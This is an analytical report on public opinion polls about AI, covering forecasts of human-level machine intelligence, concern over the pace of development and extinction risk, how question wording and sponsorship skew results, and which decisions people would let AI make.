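This threshold is lower than it sounds. The median person can't translate Japanese or write software, so a machine needs little skill to beat them at either. Cooking, cleaning and looking after children are harder tests, because most adults do them fairly well. AI Impacts' definition, which covers every task, is much stricter.

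Respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years.

| HLMI by | Median, all respondents | Median, 195 people with a computer science or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 50% |
| 2038 | 70% | 70% |
| 2068 | 88% | 73% |

Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method and got a 50% chance by 2026. A technical degree made little difference to the near-term answers.

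They doubt that the definition explains the gap between the public and the researchers, partly because of a pilot survey from July 2017. They say the pilot used the researchers' definition, and the public's median was still 44% by 2027. But the definition they print for the pilot describes systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also far easier to meet than the researchers' version. The pilot therefore doesn't rule out the definition as the explanation.

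Researchers asked in 2016 for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 10%, while the public, answering in the same format, gave a median of 70%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking about all jobs instead of all tasks lowered the median 20-year probability by 28 points, so wording could account for a good part of this 60-point gap, though probably not all of it. GovAI also cites a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median expert gave 2061 as the date for HLMI and the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039.

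Still, the public's date may not reflect a considered opinion. All 2,000 respondents gave a number for every year, presumably including some who had never thought about the question. People with no opinion might well write a number near 50%, and if many do so for the earliest year on the form, the combined forecast will reach 50% around that year.

As of December 2026, the milestone hasn't arrived, because machines are still worse than the median person at much ordinary physical work. One miss can't refute a 50% forecast, and the public's forecast may still prove closer than the researchers'.

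### The public now expects slower progress than experts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of data on AI, compares the forecasts of LEAP's experts with those of its public panel. On questions about AI's capabilities, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. For example, the experts' forecast of the FrontierMath score in 2030 was 25 points higher than the public's.

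The public was more optimistic than the experts about AI solving a major mathematics problem, and events in 2026 supported the public's view. The report's summary exaggerates the disagreement about the use of AI at work. It states that experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%, but the chapter gives the experts' forecast as 18%, which matches LEAP's own figure.

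A YouGov poll (2026) suggests that many Americans expect AI to improve very little. YouGov surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in panel online between 31 March and 2 April, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. It asked them how AI compares with professionals at 22 activities now and how it will compare in ten years. In the table, "about equal" and better answers are combined.

| Activity | AI at least equals professionals now | AI will at least equal them in ten years |
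|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Writing novels | 33% | 38% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |

Each person saw 15 randomly chosen activities, so each figure comes from about 750 answers, and the small drop for translation could be chance. But even after the largest rise, which was for driving, most people remain unconvinced that AI will match a professional driver by 2036.

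In the same poll, 10% said AI is already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to become so eventually. Those answers don't contradict the table, since "eventually" could mean 2100 and YouGov didn't define intelligence.

In 2018 the public expected human-level machines decades earlier than experts did, but by 2025 it expected slower progress than they did. Part of the reason is that experts came to expect HLMI sooner, and the date in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2061 to 2047. LEAP also gives people background figures that make a sudden leap harder to imagine, and its public panel has more practice at forecasting than most people. These surveys differ too much to show that ordinary Americans have lowered their expectations.

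### Too fast, but few want a complete stop

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, online and by telephone, between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

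Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said so about promoting innovation. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. "Human control" could mean anything from a person approving each decision to someone being able to switch the system off.

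An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC figure was seven points lower, but YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability one. A gap of that size is unremarkable between such polls, so it doesn't mean that people became less concerned over the summer.

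In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, respondents chose among four statements about what US companies should do. Of these respondents, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety.

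Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. More people chose humans, by 52% to 33%.

Several polls suggest that opinion of AI has worsened, though not steadily. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) cited an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. The share was 53% in September, so most of the rise came before the summer's alarm over AI agents. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had become less positive in 2026 after two years of improvement.

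*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults. It was published in June 2026, but respondents answered online from 7 to 16 October 2025. They first read a description of AI that gave self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and film recommendations as examples, so they were judging something much more familiar than AGI.

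Even so, 49% rated the risk to society in the top two points of a five-point scale, while only 26% rated the benefits that high. About 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 66% agreed that it would let humanity go beyond its current limits. Just over a quarter thought it was wrong to create AI whatever the benefits, and half disagreed.

People in these surveys fear more for society than for themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% saw a high risk to society, but only 24% saw a high risk to themselves. In YouGov's April poll, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% said the same of their own lives. Similarly, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs, while 36% of people in work were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Some workers may be right that their jobs are safer than average, but most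 can't be. News reports probably shape people's opinions about society more than their opinions about their own lives, which they can check against experience.

### Fear of extinction

The share of people who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" barely changed over three years of rapid progress in AI. It was 46% in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when YouGov surveyed 20,810 adults. In April 2026 it was 45%, with 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

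The Quinnipiac poll five months later got a much higher figure. It found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". One difference is that 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Leaving those people out of both polls gives:

YouGov: 45 / (45 + 38) = 54%

Quinnipiac: 73 / (73 + 25) = 74%

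This narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. Wording probably explains some of the rest, since it is easier to worry that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. Opinion may also have changed over the summer, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. The two polls don't show how much each explanation contributes, so it would be a mistake to present the polls as a trend.

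Extinction was also far from the most common worry in YouGov's poll. Deepfakes concerned 81% of respondents, a decline in human oversight 80% and the replacement of jobs 76%.

Zhang and Dafoe asked in 2018 what effect HLMI would have on humanity in the long run. About a third (34%) of respondents expected it to be harmful, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected it to be good, and 18% didn't know. The 12% isn't comparable to the average probability of 9% that AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome in 2016, because each respondent in the public survey picked one outcome, while each researcher divided 100% among five.

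Among the public, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it. On a five-point scale, support was about a quarter of a point lower than for AI in general.

### Who worries most?

The clearest divisions in 2018 were that men, people earning over $100,000 and people who had programmed were more likely to support high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). YouGov's 2026 poll shows a similar pattern in views of AI's effects on society.

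| Group | Positive effects | Negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 39% | 40% |
| Women | 23% | 50% |
| College degree | 42% | 40% |
| No degree | 25% | 48% |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 44% | 37% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 24% | 47% |
| Democrats | 29% | 51% |
| Republicans | 34% | 41% |
| Aged 18–29 | 30% | 44% |
| Aged 65 or over | 31% | 44% |

Each of these groups has only a few hundred people, so differences of five points mean little. The differences by income, education and sex are much larger. People with more money and education may expect to gain more from AI, or may have better experiences with it at work.

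Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 or over. Fortune reported that the AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by the campaign group AIPI, found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over.

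Question wording may explain some of these conflicting results. When YouGov let people choose several words for how they felt about advances in AI, 53% of the oldest group chose "concerned", compared with 39% of the youngest. But the two groups gave almost identical answers about AI's effects on society, so older people seem readier to call themselves concerned without expecting worse results. That wouldn't explain the disagreement about jobs, though. Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that Generation Z was the most pessimistic, while CBS News (2026) found in May that younger adults were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. The CBS poll, run with YouGov, had 2,064 respondents and an overall margin of error of 2.7 points, which would be larger for any single age group.

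Party differences range from almost none to very large. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saw a high risk to society. A year later, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. President Trump had by then publicly opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China, and Republicans may have followed his lead. But the question about speed is also more closely tied to government policy than the question about risk, so it might have divided the parties in 2025 too.

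Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats trusted AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. In the AP-NORC results, however, similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise human control and the protection of workers, while Republicans care more about competing with China and Democrats care more about the environment.

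Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people much. In the August 2026 Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all Americans. The share of Americans who said they were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Quinnipiac's March poll also found that more people were using AI while opinions of it got worse. Some of the new users may have had little choice because their employers introduced it.

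### When experts and the public answer the same question

Pew Research Center's 2024 study is the best comparison of expert and public attitudes because AI experts and 5,410 American adults answered the same questions. Stanford HAI reports the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

| Area | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
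| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| School education | 24% | 61% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

Experts were far more hopeful about work and medicine, but hardly anyone in either group expected AI to improve elections.

Overall, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. But when Pew asked about ten specific occupations, experts were at least as likely as the public to expect job losses in each one. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected losses, compared with 33% of the public. Stanford HAI writes that the public is generally more likely to expect losses across occupations, but its own chart shows the reverse.

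Among experts, 19% thought AI would increase the total number of jobs, compared with 5% of the public. Experts may expect new jobs to replace many of the lost ones. If so, the two groups disagree more about how the economy will adjust than about what AI will be able to do.

### Other countries

Americans are among the more pessimistic people about AI in international surveys. The research company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025 for its yearly AI Monitor. On average, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024, and 52% said such products make them nervous. Nervousness rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since. Ipsos has changed the list of countries over the years, so small changes in the average may not reflect changes in opinion.

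The differences between countries are much larger. More than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. But the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks has grown since 2022, by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Nervousness increased most in India, by 14 points between 2024 and 2025.

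Surveys averaged about 770 respondents per country, so sampling error is about 3.5 points for one year's result and 5 points for a change between years. India's increase is well outside that range, but many smaller national changes are within it.

China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement, but less than half of respondents there said they were nervous. A tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out therefore can't fully explain the excitement, since it would have raised reported nervousness too.

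A more serious problem is that the people who answer a survey may not represent their country. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall, a common problem with online surveys in poorer countries. Stanford HAI points out that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more use of AI in richer countries. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, which helps, but these controls can't make up for leaving out people who are never online.

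Ipsos relies largely on online panels, so its figures for India or Indonesia are best read as the opinions of mostly urban internet users. Comparisons among rich countries are more reliable because nearly everyone there is online.

In the Ipsos survey, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and Singapore had the highest at 81%. Pew's survey of 25 countries in the same spring found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% distrusted it. The two US figures may differ partly because regulating "responsibly" is not the same as regulating "effectively", and because the two organisations recruit respondents differently. In Pew's survey, a median of 53% across countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

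In each round of the Global Dialogues, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project surveys roughly a thousand people across dozens of countries. The sample includes places that most pollsters ignore, but has too few people from each country to compare countries.

### Few of these surveys ask about AGI

The international surveys measure opinions of the AI that people already use, or of the institutions that regulate it, and most of the American polls aren't much more specific to AGI. So a person in Jakarta who likes AI products doesn't necessarily disagree with a person in Chicago who fears AGI.

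| Survey | What it asks people to judge | How close it comes to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | HLMI | Defines it and asks for probabilities by year |
| YouGov, April 2026 | AI becoming more intelligent than people | No definition or date |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "Future AI systems" and human survival | No level of ability |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The speed of AI development | Not mentioned |
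| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI, with present-day examples | Not mentioned |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Products and services that use AI | Not mentioned |
| Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | Who can regulate AI effectively | Not mentioned |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | AI at work | Not mentioned |

LEAP's public panel forecasts specific capabilities, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, has asked separately about expert-level and superhuman AI. Otherwise, there is still little evidence of when the public expects AGI apart from a 2018 survey of one country, conducted four years before ChatGPT was released.

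## How far do wording and sponsorship shape public polls?

In a June 2026 poll, 63% of American voters chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's systems when the alternative was no regulation. Only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety rules.

Both figures come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaign for tighter control of advanced AI, and both have published polls in which most Americans want to hold back superintelligence.

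### Opinions formed on the spot

Most people have never had to decide what they think about superintelligence. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, report that 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build it. People in that position have to rely on the pollster's description, which partly shapes their answers.

In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a similar question and got 48%. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile. But its own poll also offered more answer options and recruited people online, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

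Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a similar conflict from 2025. Ipsos asked about "products and services" that use AI and found Americans almost evenly split, while Pew found far more of them concerned than excited. Second Raven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and concluded that people had different kinds of AI in mind.

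### Agreement, order and missing options

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, perhaps because agreeing is easier or more polite. A pollster can detect it by showing half the sample the opposite statement. If 80% of one half agree that AI companies should slow down, and 45% of the other half agree that these companies should speed up, then about 25% of people would probably have agreed with both.

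Few AI polls check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, but some results suggest that it matters. In Dupont and colleagues' poll, majorities wanted ten AI policies introduced immediately, yet 60% also agreed that the country should move cautiously before creating new laws. Respondents do not agree with every statement, though, and in a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46% disagreed with the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI.

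An order effect occurs when earlier questions change the answers to later ones. The full June questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that voters read several questions mentioning bioweapons and cyberattacks before saying whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. In that poll, 56% were more concerned and 18% more excited. A year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) found 50% more concerned and 10% more excited, but 38% chose "equally concerned and excited", twice the share who told AIPI they were neutral. The two polls differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of order. A pollster would have to randomise the order within one poll to measure it.

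Leaving out "don't know" makes people who are unsure appear to have an opinion. In September 2023, AIPI reported that 71% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 29% favoured less caution, which leaves nobody undecided. In the same poll, 47% opposed making powerful models freely available and 23% supported it, which leaves 30% who chose neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) avoids this problem by including people who are unsure or refuse to answer in its percentages.

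Three American polls from 2023 suggest that leaving out a middle option can matter even more. Two are in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024), and the third is in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

| Poll | Slow down, or too fast | Present pace is fine | Speed up, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIMS | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
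| AIPI, July | 72% | no such answer listed | 12% |

Some of AIPI's 72% would presumably have chosen the present pace if the poll had offered that option. But in all three polls, far more people wanted slower development than faster.

### AIPI's 63%

The AI Policy Institute's best-known figure on superintelligence comes from a YouGov online poll of 1,118 voters, conducted from 2 to 6 September 2023 with a margin of error of 3.2 points, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. Of those surveyed, 63% agreed with the proposed goal for regulation, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

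The coverage is less clear about what respondents agreed with. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* quotes the question as being about "delaying super intelligence", but its headline says voters want to prevent it "from ever being achieved". Someone who wants ten more years of safety research would support a delay but reject permanent prevention.

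The 21% who didn't know also matter. Without them, the result would be:

63 / (63 + 16) = 80%

If AIPI had forced undecided respondents to choose and they had split evenly, the result would have been about 74%. AIPI deserves credit for leaving them in the results.

*Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), openly describes a need to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. In its defence, AIPI points out that YouGov repeated some of its questions word for word in 2023 and got similar results. This is good evidence that AIPI's samples are sound, but it can't show that the questions are fair, because YouGov used the same ones.

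The 2026 poll, of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, gives a better idea of what the 63% may have meant.

| Choice offered, June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% to 66% |

The AI Policy Institute itself interprets support for the ban as mainly a rejection of having no rules. Many people who wanted to delay superintelligence in 2023 may have had the same motive.

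However, its report says that the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these three did not. The guardrails option was worded as a way to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, with no mention of drawbacks. Other questions in the poll included critics' objections, and support for those policies was lower, ranging from 55% for international safety standards to about 70% for whistleblower protection and cybersecurity rules.

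### FLI's 64%

The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025, by text message and through a panel. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points and says that the firm selected everyone at random. But if the panel consists of volunteers, selecting from it at random still produces a sample of volunteers.

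Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans across many tasks, and later one of "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The superhuman description listed abilities such as making scientific discoveries, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. Respondents then read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks", and finally that proponents expect "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks".

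This text mentions both sides, but it presents only the view that the transition would be fast, which the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought unlikely.

Respondents also rated benefits and risks as reasons for or against development. 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad.

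The main results below come from both the report and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Figures marked "about" come from subtraction.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Positions the pollster calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
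| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The 64% in FLI's headline is the sum of the first two rows for superhuman AI. This total fairly represents the people who oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions, but fewer than half of them want it never to exist.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) use of the 5% is much harder to defend. FLI describes this group as the only supporters of the "status quo", but the poll had a separate option for developing AI through normal business processes, which is how companies currently develop it. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes the 11% who accept normal commercial development, everyone in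 the ambiguous group and people who gave no opinion.

Support for regulation was also less specific than it sounds. Among respondents, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Slightly more supported regulation like that for software than supported the pause, so at least 28% supported both (64 + 64 − 100). They might want one now and the other later, but some may have approved of anything that sounded responsible.

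The Future of Life Institute asked about a prohibition again in February 2026, in an online poll of 1,004 likely voters with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Its *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Only 9% disagreed, but 24% were not sure, compared with 13% or 14% for nearby statements about human control. Before answering, the voters had chosen one statement from each of six pairs. In most pairs, the cautious statement promised things like human control or the protection of children, while the other defended speed, scale or lighter rules.

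### A poll from the other side

Dupont and colleagues' 2024 poll, by the research company Public First, is the closest counterpart from a source friendlier to industry. Its report lists no sponsor, so the poll can't be called industry-funded. But Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, wrote the foreword, in which he calls for rules that foster innovation and says the media regularly vilify AI companies.

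Public First and AIPI both asked Americans to choose between speed and caution.

| Poll | Speed | Caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2024 | Stay at the frontier, with the world's most powerful systems | Develop AI responsibly, even if China takes the lead | 43% to 35% for speed |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Help American companies develop AI quickly, without new reviews | Check models for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks | 69% to 19% for caution |

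Public First's question mentioned a downside only for the cautious option, and AIPI's question described AI's dangers only in the cautious option. Events between 2024 and 2026 may also have changed opinions, but each poll's wording favoured the answer that proved more popular.

Even so, only 23% of respondents in the Public First poll thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. That result is more persuasive than a similar one from FLI would be, because it doesn't help the case made in the foreword.

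Defenders of the industry also complain about loaded polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to test Democratic campaign messages about AI. It accepts that public anxiety about AI is real.

### What would a neutral version change?

A neutral question on superintelligence would describe what the system can do, give each side an argument of similar length and strength, and include the present course and "don't know" among the answers. No poll has compared FLI's or AIPI's superintelligence questions with such a version, but polls on a six-month pause in AI development give a rough idea of how much the wording might matter.

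In April 2023, YouGov found 69% support for a pause after showing people a message in favour of it. Support was 58% to 61% in its follow-up questions. Rethink Priorities then wrote a more neutral version, saying that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had called for a pause and that others disagreed. It found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The opposing argument may not have made much difference, because one of YouGov's versions also included one and support was still 60%.

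On this evidence, neutral wording would probably reduce support for restrictions by ten or twenty points and leave more people on neither side. Opponents of building superintelligence would still outnumber supporters, but support for prohibition might fall below half.

Polls with identical wording can also produce different results. In summer 2023, three polls asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

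| Poll | Sample | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% |
| YouGov, June | 2,000 adults | 55% | 18% |
| AIPI and YouGov, July | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% |

AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults. It also asked about accidental catastrophes and threats to humanity's existence, and if those questions came first, they could have made respondents more likely to agree.

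### Concern and ranking

People express much more concern about AI when asked about it directly than when asked to compare it with other risks. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults through the website Prolific and asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that 4% would choose AI and 42% would choose nuclear war. Climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also ranked above AI.

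These results are compatible, since someone can worry about AI and still think nuclear war more likely. Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all. So the 46% doesn't mean that nearly half the country was preoccupied with AI.

AI ranked higher in Public First's 2024 poll, where 22% of respondents gave superintelligence more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 100 years, compared with 17% for an asteroid and 30% for climate change. But respondents could rate each danger separately, so the result doesn't show that AI had moved up in people's ranking of dangers since 2023.

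The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction was likely left AI off their list, and this group made up 25% of all voters polled.

A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care about AI, so "don't care" is too strong. But it would be strange to consider extinction likely and still think two other issues more urgent. Many of these voters probably meant something weaker by "likely", or had not thought about the question before the pollster asked.

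### How easily do arguments change people's minds?

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it and estimated the chance again.

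In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments for the main round, in which 20% of respondents raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

Much of this movement may have been noise. People who answered with a slider often changed their estimates, perhaps because they couldn't find the same spot again. AI Impacts included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising estimates. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising them. One reader suggested that it lowered people's estimates by mentioning a 5% risk, which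 was less than many had given.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a larger shift at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

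The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose by about six points. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

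Results from such a self-selected audience are weak evidence about the general public. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, and some participants may have felt expected to report more worry after the talk. The authors think participants' increased confidence suggests they really changed their minds, but social pressure could also have raised their confidence. Neither study followed up with participants, so these shifts may not have lasted.

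### How to check a headline

Anyone who sees a headline about what the public wants from AGI or superintelligence can find the full questionnaire and ask:

- What exactly did people agree to? A delay, a six-month pause, a ban until experts are satisfied and a permanent ban are different policies.
- What had they read beforehand? Both the description and earlier questions can bring dangers or benefits to mind.
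- What else could they choose? Look for the present course, moderate regulation and "don't know".
- Did the question attach a cost to only one side?
- Does the headline combine answers? Everyone who didn't choose "as quickly as possible" is not an opponent of AI development.
- Does the poll measure concern or priority? A poll that lets people worry about everything can't show what they worry about most.
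- Who wrote the questions, and would they have published a different result? AI Impacts warns that for Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, the decision to release a survey may depend on what it found.
- Has a pollster with different aims found something similar?

The margin of error does not account for the effects of wording or sponsorship, so Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) warns separately that the wording and order of questions can influence results.

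## Which responsibilities do people not want machines to have?

In a Rutgers University survey from the summer of 2026, 34% of Americans would let AI assist with hiring as long as it didn't make the final decision, while fewer than 10% would let it make that decision without human supervision. Answers about what machines should be allowed to do depend heavily on whether the machine assists or decides, and many polls don't specify which.

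### Four levels of delegation

A question about giving a decision to AI can mean at least four things. Suppose a prisoner applies for parole.

- **AI advises:** software estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend, and the parole board decides.
- **AI decides with human approval:** the software drafts a decision, but nothing happens until an official signs it.
- **AI decides and can be overruled:** the software's decision takes effect at once, unless an official steps in to reverse it.
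- **AI decides alone:** no one reviews the decision.

When an official is busy, requiring their approval has different results from allowing them to overrule the software. If the software recommends releasing a prisoner, the prisoner stays in a cell until the official signs, whereas a prisoner released without a signature may already have gone home by the time the official reviews the case. An official who signs 200 drafts a day without reading them is, in practice, letting the software decide alone.

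Rutgers asked 5,154 adults from online panels about using AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% said AI shouldn't be used at all. For parole, 26% would let it assist, at most 54% rejected any use, and under 10% accepted unsupervised decisions. These answers total less than 90%, so more than a tenth of people presumably weren't sure. The survey also had no option for someone who would let AI decide on loans, provided a person could reverse the decision.

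Most polls are vaguer than this. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from a probability panel, conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025. The survey asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas, including these eight.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
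|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
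| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

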